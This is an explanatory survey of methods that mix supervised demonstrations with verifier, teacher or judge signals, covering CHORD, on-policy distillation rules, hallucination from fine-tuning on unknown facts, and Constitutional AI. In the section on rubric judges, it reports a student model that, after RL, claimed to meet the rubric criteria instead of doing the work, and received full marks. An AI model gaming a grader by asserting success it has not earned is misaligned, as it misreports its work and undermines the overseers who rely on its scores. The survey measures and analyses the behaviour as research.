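Zhang and colleagues also tried basing the imitation weight on the verifier's rewards, with $\mu = \max(0, \tau - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the student's average reward and $\tau$ is a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a student that averages 0.3 imitates with a weight of 0.2, and imitation stops once the average reaches 0.5. This rule scored 78.1% on tool use, slightly above the fixed schedule's 77.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cut the score to 75.6%, so the threshold needs tuning, as the fixed schedule did.

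### Which of the expert's tokens count

The coefficient $\mu$ treats every token of a demonstration alike. The second version, CHORD-φ, keeps $\mu$ fixed at 0.1 and multiplies each token's SFT loss by

$$\phi = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the student currently gives the expert's token. The weight is 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 again at $p = 0.99$. A token the student finds as likely as not therefore counts about 25 times as much as one at either extreme.

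Although the weights are similar at the two extremes, they mainly affect tokens the student finds very unlikely. Plain SFT raises the student's raw score for the expert's token in proportion to $1-p$, so it barely raises the score of a token with a probability of 0.99, even without the weight. For a very unlikely token, the weight cuts the increase by a factor of about 100. The student therefore learns almost nothing when the expert breaks off with "Wait" where the student would almost never do so, but if it already gives "Alternatively" a 30% chance, it learns to write it more often.

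The formula doesn't account for whether the expert's token helped solve the problem, so an essential step that the student would never take gets the same tiny weight as a verbal habit.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which puts one expert solution into a group with seven of the student's own. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the student fails all seven attempts, the average is 1/8 and the expert's solution has an advantage of 0.875. If the student succeeds six times, that advantage falls to 0.125, and if it succeeds every time, to zero. The demonstration therefore counts for less the more often the student's attempts pass the verifier. SuperRL uses an all-or-nothing version of this rule, imitating the demonstration only when every attempt fails.

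Yan and colleagues found that the student then mainly reinforced expert tokens to which it already assigned high probability. To correct this, they replaced $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+0.1)$, which strengthens the learning signal from unlikely tokens. The table shows how strongly each method reinforces a single expert token, before multiplying by $\mu$ or the advantage.

| Student's probability $p$ | Plain SFT: $1-p$ | CHORD-φ: $p(1-p)^2$ | LUFFY: $0.1\,p(1-p)/(p+0.1)^2$ |
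|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.069 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |

CHORD-φ's gradient on an expert token's logit is largest when the student gives that token a probability of one in three, while LUFFY's is largest at about one in twelve.

Both designs may have worked for their inventors because they started from different kinds of model. Yan and colleagues mostly trained base models, which have no settled way of answering for unfamiliar tokens to disrupt. Zhang and colleagues trained models that already had a settled way of answering. When they tried a weight that favours unlikely tokens much more strongly than LUFFY's, AMC accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for reinforcement learning alone in the same set-up. Training on only the 5% of tokens where the student was most uncertain gave 58.8%, close to the 59.7% with $p(1-p)$. The exact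 formula therefore probably matters less than avoiding tokens at either extreme of probability.

### Results and the expert's verbosity

The table gives percentages, except for the last column. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use | Tokens per mathematics solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 | 659 |
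| SFT, best checkpoint | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 8,442 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 | 1,423 |
| Best SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 | 4,830 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 | 76.1 | – |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 | 6,081 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 | 2,444 |

CHORD's lead over the two-stage sequence is small. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so a one-point difference there is less than a third of a question. Its lead over reinforcement learning alone is much larger on mathematics. The MMLU-Pro scores are hard to interpret, because training on mathematics can't have taught the student law or history. Part of the rise probably came from the student following the required answer format more often.

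With $\mu$ alone, the student adopted the expert's style almost completely, and its solutions came within 1% of the expert's average length. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem asking how long a bus ride from 7:43 to 8:22 takes. The original model answered 61 minutes. After reinforcement learning, the student added 17 and 22 minutes and stopped at the correct 39. The SFT student also found 39 early, but kept looking for other methods, got 77 from one, and needed several more paragraphs to return to 39. The CHORD-μ student solved the problem three ways in the same think-aloud manner. The CHORD-φ student wrote a shorter, more orderly solution, but still confirmed the answer by a second method, as the expert does.

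A less capable expert can be better to imitate if its style is closer to the student's. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the expert on tool use, the score for SFT followed by reinforcement learning rose from 76.1% to 77.7%. CHORD-φ's score hardly changed, as expected, because the method already gives unfamiliar tokens less weight. Imitation hurt a weaker student more. SFT lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's AMC score from 33.1% to 22.5%, while CHORD-φ raised it to 41.9%.

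One experiment did use a learned critic, a Qwen model that judged responses to medical questions with no checkable answer. CHORD-φ scored 81.3, compared with 76.8 for reinforcement learning alone. Its responses were also 65% longer, and such judges tend to score longer responses higher, so some of that gain may not be real.

### The comparison that failed to replicate

By early 2026, many papers had reported that mixing expert traces into reinforcement learning (RL) worked better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by RL. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states that separate stages let the bias from SFT grow too large. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traced much of the reported advantage of mixing to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines.

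To save memory, developers split a batch of examples into smaller pieces, compute the updates piece by piece and add them up. In DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, one configuration silently dropped every piece but the first. The other bug, found in several training programs, averaged the pieces' average losses without weighting them by length. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the true average is 1.1, but the faulty one is 1.5. Fixing both bugs raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0, almost entirely because of the DeepSpeed fix.

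With working software, the ordinary sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0 on six mathematics tests, and even SFT alone scored 52.2. The reported scores for the mixed methods were 53.2 for SRFT, the best of them, and 50.1 for LUFFY. SRFT still led the ordinary sequence on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary sequence scored 43.7 on the mathematics tests and the best mixed method 21.5. Limozin and colleagues explain that Llama had seen little mathematics, so its own attempts earned almost no reward until SFT had taught it the basics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found that a small Llama model needed SFT on explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning helped much.

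Limozin and colleagues did not test CHORD, but they list it among the methods whose baselines may need checking. Zhang and colleagues ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, which has the averaging bug. Some LLaMA-Factory configurations can also be affected by the DeepSpeed bug, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which configuration they used. CHORD's narrow lead over the two-stage sequence is therefore doubtful. Its lead over reinforcement learning alone is more reliable, since both methods ran in a separate program. The initial dip is probably real too, because CHORD-μ's rewards dipped in that program.

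The two studies also differed in their starting models and the number of demonstrations. Limozin and colleagues gave base models about 46,000 demonstrations, while Zhang and colleagues gave 5,000 to a model already trained as an assistant. When Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 instead, the AIME score from SFT alone rose from about 15% to 24%, and their combined approach reached 33%.

An outside test of CHORD had mixed results. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran it on logic puzzles with a very small base model. CHORD solved 11.4% of puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for the SFT baseline, but only 31.25% within eight attempts, compared with the baseline's 40%. Its answers had apparently become less varied. The paper notes that CHORD was not designed for base models. A later method, *GAC* (2026), uses CHORD's loss and token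 weight but adjusts $\mu$ according to how noisy the two signals are.

### Correct facts that teach a model to invent

On mathematics problems, the verifier can signal when imitation has led the student to a wrong answer. Factual demonstrations can do harm even when they are correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Suppose an annotator correctly writes that a little-known town is in Hubbard County, but the student has not learned this fact. SFT then trains the student to name a specific county without any basis in what it has learned.

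In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times under varied prompts and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

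The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned most of them, and the damage was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

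Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline. With half the training facts unknown, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all test questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for a model that always answered. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

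Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model probably learns a general habit of answering without grounds. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in Qwen and Llama models but found evidence for a different cause. They taught a model invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. Both kinds were equally unknown, so both should have taught the habit. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million realistic names, compared with at most 4 for the codes. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently shifts the model's answers about similar names, such as Milan.

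Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of this forgetting by penalising divergence from a copy of the model saved after one pass on known facts. They measured divergence on the training examples, not on the model's own outputs. Scores on known facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

Both studies used short questions. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used 3,468 real conversations written by volunteers. They split each answer into claims, tested the student model on each factual claim, and had another model rewrite the answer without the claims the student couldn't recall. This removed about a fifth of the factual claims. When the student later wrote 500 short biographies, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36.0% to 56.2%.

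Much of that gain came from refusals. The student refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT. The figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported ones fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Training on the student's own answers instead of the volunteers' did not help, because the student's answers already contained invented facts. CHORD's token weight might offer some protection, because it gives almost no weight to a name the student would almost never have written, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure invented facts in any of their tests.

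## On-policy distillation: a teacher's probabilities against a verifier's verdict

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the answers, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Because the student trains on its own text, it avoids the mismatch between training and test text that comes from imitating written solutions. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among recent models trained this way.

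The teacher's probabilities serve as a demonstration, since they show what a stronger model would write at every point. In mathematics and code, a verifier can also check the finished answer. The two signals conflict when the teacher gives a low probability to a solution that passes the check, or a high probability to one that fails it. Several teams proposed rules for these conflicts in 2026, and most use the verifier's result to determine when to apply the teacher's signal.

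### How the teacher scores an answer

When the student $\pi_\theta$ writes token $o_t$ in answer to a prompt $x$, the teacher $\pi_T$ reads the same text up to that point. The token's score is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(o_t \mid x, o_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t}).$$

If the student gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −1.10 and training makes the token less likely. A solution of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 signals, compared with a single verdict from a verifier. On average, the updates reduce the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The formula does not depend on whether the final answer is right.

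The average score over a whole answer is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write that exact text. In that case the teacher "approves" of the answer, and otherwise it disapproves. Suppose a student has four possible solutions to a problem, each treated as a single token:

| Solution | Verdict | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | Right | 20% | 50% | +0.92 |
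| Unusual method | Right | 30% | 24% | −0.22 |
| Plausible slip | Wrong | 10% | 16% | +0.47 |
| Muddled attempt | Wrong | 40% | 10% | −1.39 |

The teacher and the verifier agree on the standard method and the muddled attempt. They disagree on the unusual method, which is right but has a negative score, and the plausible slip, which is wrong but has a positive score. The student writes one of the two disputed solutions 40% of the time, but copying the teacher completely would still raise its accuracy from 50% to 74%.

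### Dropping the answers in conflict

In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) train only on answers where the teacher and the verifier agree. Their rule, RG-OPD, keeps a successful answer if the teacher's probabilities favor it and a failed one if they disfavor it. It counts an answer as successful only if its reward is above the average for that prompt. When every answer to a prompt is right, none is above average, so the rule treats them all as failures and keeps only those the teacher's probabilities disfavor.

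A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student learned from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, its average score on six tests was 45.59 before training, 50.90 after ordinary on-policy distillation, and 53.74 after RG-OPD. The paper's results section reports a 6.8-point gain over ordinary distillation, but the averages differ by 2.84 points, which matches the 2.8 in the paper's introduction. Both kinds of distillation lowered the student's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 52.2 to 48.7 with RG-OPD and to 46.1 with ordinary distillation.

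Gan and colleagues' rule, RA-OPD, judges each answer by its own verdict instead of comparing it with the group, so one answer per prompt is enough. If $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $G$ is the answer's average score, the rule keeps the answer when

$$(2R-1)\,G \ge 0.$$

Training took 4.48 hours, compared with 4.38 for ordinary distillation. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 26.30 before training.

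| Answers used for distillation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of them | 44.34 |
| All except right answers with negative scores | 45.31 |
| All except wrong answers with positive scores | 45.83 |
| Only answers without a conflict (RA-OPD) | 49.43 |
| Only answers with a conflict | 43.41 |

RA-OPD's gain of 5.09 points is large, but the last row is hard to reconcile with the explanation for it. Training only on conflicting answers raised accuracy by 17 points, to within a point of ordinary distillation. It should have helped little if the teacher's guidance on those answers misled the student. Gan and colleagues conclude that these answers contain useful token-level information mixed with noise.

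RA-OPD also dropped 48.63% of answers on average for the Qwen3 student and 68.23% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student. The definition of a conflict is a more likely reason for these high figures than a stronger model giving harmful guidance on half to two-thirds of the answers.

### Why nearly every score is negative

Because the student writes the answers, the average score follows from the definition of KL divergence:

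$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_T(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) \le 0.$$

A student most often writes the answers to which it assigns high probability, including any to which it assigns a higher probability than the teacher does. In the four-solution example, the average score is −0.39, and 70% of the student's answers have negative scores.

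This effect is much larger for long answers. If a 1,000-token solution has an average score of −0.05 per token, the teacher was $e^{50}$ times less likely than the student to write that exact text. Much of the gap may come from wording, such as "so" where the teacher would have written "hence". As the student becomes more like the teacher, that text becomes rarer, but other correct solutions can take its place. A negative score on a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the teacher's guidance is bad.

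Because the probabilities must add up to one, the effect of a small update on an answer's probability depends on how its score compares with the average. The unusual method scores −0.22, above the average of −0.39. If the student moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher (by mixing log-probabilities and rescaling), the method's probability rises slightly, from 30% to 30.4%, because the muddled attempt loses far more. It falls to 24% only once the student matches the teacher completely. A threshold of zero would count this right answer as a conflict from the start.

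### Which answers RA-OPD dropped

Gan and colleagues note that the average score can't be positive and report how often it was negative. From those figures, we can infer limits on what their rule dropped. All shares below are of the student's answers, averaged over training.

| | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 48.63% | 68.23% |
| Negative score | 94.25% | 92.46% |
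| Wrong with a positive score, at most | 5.75% | 7.54% |
| Right with a negative score, at least | 42.88% | 60.69% |

At least 88% of the dropped answers were therefore right but had negative scores. RA-OPD kept a right answer only if its score was zero or higher, so it kept at most about 11% of right answers in the Qwen3 run and 10% in the other.

This contradicts the paper's description of training, in which nearly all correct answers are kept at the beginning and more are kept later. If the first "kept" should be "dropped", the description fits both the averages and the later increase.

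RA-OPD succeeded even though the student learned mostly from its mistakes. In the Qwen3 run, at least 89% of the answers the method kept were wrong ones that the teacher disapproved of. *DiffGate* (2026) deliberately applies the teacher's guidance only to failed answers, with more weight on harder prompts, and applies the verifier's rewards to all answers. It raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts in all four settings tested.

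The ablations suggest that wrong answers with positive scores do more harm per answer than right answers with negative scores. Excluding these wrong answers gained 1.49 points, and excluding these right answers gained 0.97. If the shares were similar in those runs, the first exclusion removed under 6% of the data and the second removed over 40%. Neither result explains why excluding both gained 5.09 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains.

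The same arithmetic may explain why the share of tokens that RG-OPD kept fell from about 90% to 70% during training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute the fall to the shrinking gap between student and teacher. But if most scores were negative, the rule would also have dropped more answers because the student got more of them right.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Suppose a student writes four answers to one prompt. The two right answers have total scores of −12 and −15, and the two wrong ones have total scores of −30 and −35. With a threshold of zero, both right answers count as conflicts, even though the teacher ranks them above both wrong ones.

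Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this by calculating a correlation within each prompt's group of $n$ answers:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(V_i-\bar V)(D_i-\bar D)}{\sigma_V\,\sigma_D}.$$

$V_i$ is the verdict on answer $i$, and $D_i$ is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability of writing that answer to the starting model's probability, where the starting model is the student before training. Bars mark averages and $\sigma$ marks standard deviations. Subtracting the averages removes the offset that makes nearly every score negative. If the four scores above come from the beginning of training, when the student is still identical to its starting model, $c$ is 0.98, which is almost perfect agreement.

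Their method, VOPD, then has the student imitate an adjusted teacher,

$$q \propto \pi_T^{\,1+\lambda c}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\lambda c},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ is 0.25. When $c$ is positive, the target goes past the teacher, exaggerating the ways in which it differs from the starting model. When $c$ is negative, the target moves back towards the starting model. The average correlation stayed positive throughout training, but it was negative for a sizeable minority of prompts. This is a very different picture from the one RA-OPD's dropped shares suggest, though the models and data were different too.

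A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 53.32 on eight mathematics tests with VOPD and 50.88 with ordinary distillation. A student trained to go past the teacher by the same fixed amount on every prompt, regardless of the verifier's verdicts, averaged 52.34, so the verifier accounts for less than half of the improvement. One reason may be that about 65% of the groups were all right or all wrong. The correlation is undefined for those groups, so VOPD also used the fixed amount for them.

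Comparing answers within a group does not always work better than using a threshold of zero. Gan and colleagues tested an earlier rule, Uni-OPD, which requires every right answer to a prompt to outscore every wrong one by a margin. It scored 45.20 on the tests where RA-OPD scored 49.43, and took more than three times as long. A single badly ranked answer makes the whole group fail Uni-OPD's requirement, and the rule does nothing for groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The result still counts against the idea that overcounting conflicts must damage training. RA-OPD may work well because it puts more weight on wrong answers, even if many of the conflicts it removes aren't real.

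### Testing the teacher on each prompt

In *Verify Before You Distill*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) test whether the teacher can solve a problem before using its scores to train the student. In their method, TGOPD, the teacher makes three attempts at each prompt, and the verifier checks them. If at least two pass, the student learns only from the teacher's token scores. Otherwise it learns only from the verifier, through GRPO.

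If the teacher solves a problem with probability $p$, it passes this test with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. A teacher that is right 90% of the time passes 97% of the time, and one that is right 30% of the time still passes 22% of the time, so three attempts let some poor guidance through. With five attempts, requiring three correct answers worked best. Requiring all five lowered one competition score to 52.0, below the 54.3 of ordinary distillation, probably because it rejected too much good guidance.

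The test is worth running because the teacher's confidence can't replace it. The team collected ten teacher answers to each of 2,400 prompts per subject and called a prompt reliable if at least seven passed. A randomly chosen reliable prompt had higher teacher confidence than a randomly chosen unreliable one 73% of the time in mathematics, but only 51% of the time in code, which is close to chance.

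On prompts where fewer than half of the teacher's ten answers passed, its most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time in code and 61% in mathematics. These error rates are high partly because of how the prompts were selected. At least six of the ten answers to each prompt were wrong, so an answer picked at random would have been wrong at least 60% of the time. The mathematics figure is close to that minimum, which suggests that confidence helped somewhat there. The code figure would show that confidence is useless only if the average answer to those prompts was wrong about as often.

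The same paper reports results for RG-OPD with the same students and teachers, so the comparison is fairer than one between separate papers. The averages cover seven tests of mathematics, code and instruction following.

| Training | 4-billion student | 35-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.91 | 58.74 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 54.57 | 62.44 |
| RG-OPD | 56.29 | 62.06 |
| TGOPD | 56.67 | 63.53 |

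TGOPD's lead was small, and for the larger student RG-OPD was slightly worse than no rule. TGOPD's clearest success was on a programming test, where the larger student scored 60.0 before training, 60.2 after ordinary distillation, 57.0 after RG-OPD and 64.0 after TGOPD.

Much of the benefit came from skipping the prompts on which the teacher failed the test. For the smaller student on mathematics, skipping them raised the average from 62.20 to 63.52, and learning from the verifier instead raised it to 64.67. When the smaller student trained on all the subjects together, skipping the prompts worked better than using the verifier.

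The extra attempts add little training time because the teacher's processors would otherwise sit idle while the student writes. Their average use rose from 9.8% to 78.9% in one run, and training steps took 5.9% longer in another. But a teacher that passes can still give a low score to a student's correct answer because it would have solved the problem differently. TGOPD follows the teacher's score in such cases, whereas RG-OPD and RA-OPD usually drop the answer.

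### When a good teacher gives bad advice

A teacher can also recommend a step that works for the teacher but not for the student. Suppose a student begins a proof by substitution half the time and by induction half the time. It completes 60% of the substitution proofs and 10% of the induction proofs, so it succeeds 35% of the time. The teacher is excellent at induction and chooses it 80% of the time. If the student also starts choosing induction 80% of the time but gets no better at completing either kind of proof, its success rate falls to 20%.

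Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, give the general condition. Let $Q$ be the student's chance of reaching a right answer if it writes a given token and then carries on by itself. Move the student's choice of that token a small distance $\varepsilon$ towards the teacher's, and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. At the starting point,

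$$\frac{d\,\text{KL}}{d\varepsilon} = -\operatorname{Var}(A), \qquad \frac{d\,\text{reward}}{d\varepsilon} = \operatorname{Cov}(A, Q),$$

where $A$ is the token's score and the variance and covariance are over the student's own choices. Imitation therefore brings the student closer to the teacher whenever the scores differ, but it lowers the reward if the covariance is negative. In the proof example the covariance is −0.17. A covariance compares each score with the average, so it doesn't matter that most scores are negative.

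The condition assumes that the student's later steps stay the same. In real training, the teacher also scores those steps, and the student may become good at induction. A negative covariance therefore indicates an immediate loss but doesn't rule out a later gain.

The covariance is also hard to measure, because estimating $Q$ requires many continuations from the same point. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) estimates a closely related quantity from the student's ordinary answers and their rewards. Its method reinforces a token suggested by the teacher only if that token improves the student's own chance of success. The paper also proves that distillation can lower the reward even with a stronger teacher, and that adding a reinforcement learning term doesn't guarantee an improvement.

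Other rules use the answer's verdict as a rough substitute for $Q$. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, object that RG-OPD throws away useful tokens along with the rest of an answer. Their rule, OPDVR, keeps only the tokens with positive scores in right answers and only those with negative scores in wrong ones. Xu and colleagues' R²-OPD removes nothing. It multiplies each token's score by

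$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{z A_t}{\nu}\right),$$

where $z$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $\nu$ is the median size of the scores in that answer. It then rescales the scores so that their total size stays the same.

Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the weights are nearly equal for most tokens. A score 1,000 times the median gets a weight of 0.73 if it agrees with the verdict and 0.27 if it doesn't, while a score ten times the median gets about 0.50 either way. The median may be tiny in practice, because both models give many tokens a probability near 1. Over three runs, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 42.7% accuracy on seven mathematics tests with ordinary distillation, 45.0% with OPDVR and 46.2% with R²-OPD.

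### When the arbiter is a judge

All these rules depend on a verifier, and *Verify Before You Distill* leaves tasks without one to future work. Sabbaghi and colleagues mention methods that check the teacher's suggestions with a reward model instead. A learned critic can be wrong, and the damage depends on the pattern of its errors and how the pipeline uses its verdicts.

Xu and colleagues' ablations give some idea of how much wrong verdicts hurt performance. When they shuffled the verdicts among answers, R²-OPD's average on three tests fell by 1.7 points, to 44.1. When they reversed the rule, so that it favoured scores that contradicted the verdict, the average fell by 3.8 points, to 41.9. Ordinary distillation, which uses no verdicts, averaged 42.6 on the same tests. Random verdicts therefore removed about half of the method's advantage, and consistently wrong ones left the student slightly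 worse off than ordinary distillation did. Each ablation was run only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

A rule that only drops answers can tolerate quite a lot of random error from the judge. Suppose the teacher's guidance is harmful on 20% of answers, and the judge misclassifies 15% of them at random. The rule then drops 29% of the answers, and the guidance is harmful on only 4% of the rest. But if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the teacher, it may miss every harmful case while still rejecting 15% of the good ones. In that case, the harmful share rises from 20% to 23%.

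Judges also make errors that a student can learn to exploit. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on health and science questions, using a rubric of weighted criteria for each question. A Qwen judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They compared SFT on the teacher's written answers with on-policy distillation as ways to prepare a student for this reinforcement learning. In both cases, the teacher could see the rubric but the student couldn't.

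After SFT, reinforcement learning taught the student to claim that it had met the criteria. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it described what a derivation would contain and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks. The student that had started with distillation wrote out equations and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first student's answers and 1.7% of the second's. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims. The first student's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. Both teachers had seen the rubric, so access to it can't explain the difference.

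The harm such an answer does depends on the rule. If a judge replaced the verifier in RA-OPD, it would approve the empty derivation and the teacher probably wouldn't. RA-OPD would then drop the answer, so the student would lose the teacher's correction but get no reward for the trick. In TGOPD, the judge would also grade the teacher's three attempts. If it marked down honest derivations, more prompts would fail the test. On those prompts the student would learn from the judge alone, which would reward the trick.

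A judge's score also has no natural dividing line between right and wrong. An answer that meets 60% of a rubric could count as a success or a failure, depending on where someone sets the cut-off. VOPD's correlation could use the scores as they are, although Shi and colleagues tested it only with a verifier.

Another option is to give the rubric to the teacher instead of a judge. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the student that can see the rubric. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, this method beat reinforcement learning with a rubric judge by up to 0.10 out of 1, and it needed an eighth as many generated answers per prompt. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a similar method.

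Wang and colleagues found the opposite at first. The judge used in training scored distillation alone below direct reinforcement learning on all three of their benchmarks. For the final results, they used a different judge, which had to quote evidence from an answer before giving credit. Distillation then scored higher on the science questions, by 0.705 to 0.651 for a 7-billion-parameter student. Reinforcement learning still scored higher on research questions, by 0.672 to 0.614, but part of its original advantage may have come from the first judge's mistakes. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best result on every benchmark, and in that order the judge influences the student last.

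Some methods judge outputs by a standard derived from the teacher. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes one called ROPD, which writes rubrics from the differences between the teacher's and student's answers, then scores the student by them. It doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so it works with teachers whose text is the only available output. But the rubrics are based on what distinguishes the teacher's answers, so they will tend to favour the teacher even where the student's answer is better. *GATES* (2026) uses a tutor, a copy of the model that can see a source document, and accepts the tutor's answers when they agree with one another. Because there is no outside grader, a mistake the tutor makes repeatedly would pass this check.

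## Constitutional methods: a written rule decides between example and verdict

A rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain, while a constitution is a written set of principles that covers every question. A language model can use a constitution both to grade outputs and to rewrite them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and described it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a model to refuse harmful requests without paying people to label harmful answers. Their models are long out of date, but methods from 2026 still use the same basic steps.

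### How Constitutional AI edits a demonstration

The process started with a model trained on human feedback solely for helpfulness. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended a fictitious app. A program then added a fixed request to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer, and the model replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The program next added a request to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble. Finally, the program paired the user's question with the rewritten answer, omitting the steps in between, and used the pair as an SFT example.

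In InstructGPT, the demonstrations and the critic acted on the same weights at different stages. Here the critic changes the demonstration before the policy learns from it, so nothing trains the policy towards the original answer.

Bai and colleagues took 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model, and put the answer to each through four rounds of criticism and rewriting. Each round used a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

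The criticisms were often worse than the rewrites. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first rewrite already advises against theft and suggests food banks. The fourth criticism is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the fourth rewrite no longer mentions that theft is illegal. Large models did almost as well when they skipped the criticism and went straight to the rewrite, so most of the improvement probably came from the instruction to remove harmful content. Successive rewrites scored higher for harmlessness on a reward model trained on human comparisons, but lower on one trained only on helpfulness.

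### Machine verdicts on harm, human verdicts on helpfulness

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge read both answers and a randomly selected principle, then chose the less harmful answer. One principle was to pick the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A single reward model learned from 182,831 of these verdicts and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the policy was trained against that reward model.

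The reward model learned from the judge's probabilities and not just its choices. If the judge gives answer A a probability of $q$, and $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, the loss for that pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is smallest at $\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. A judge that is 75% sure therefore asks for a gap of 1.1 points. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason before choosing, it usually committed itself completely, and a probability of 99% asks for a gap of 4.6. The policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better, and it caps the gap at 0.41. Because the human verdicts on helpfulness went into the same reward model, the cap probably also kept the judge's view of harm from overwhelming them.

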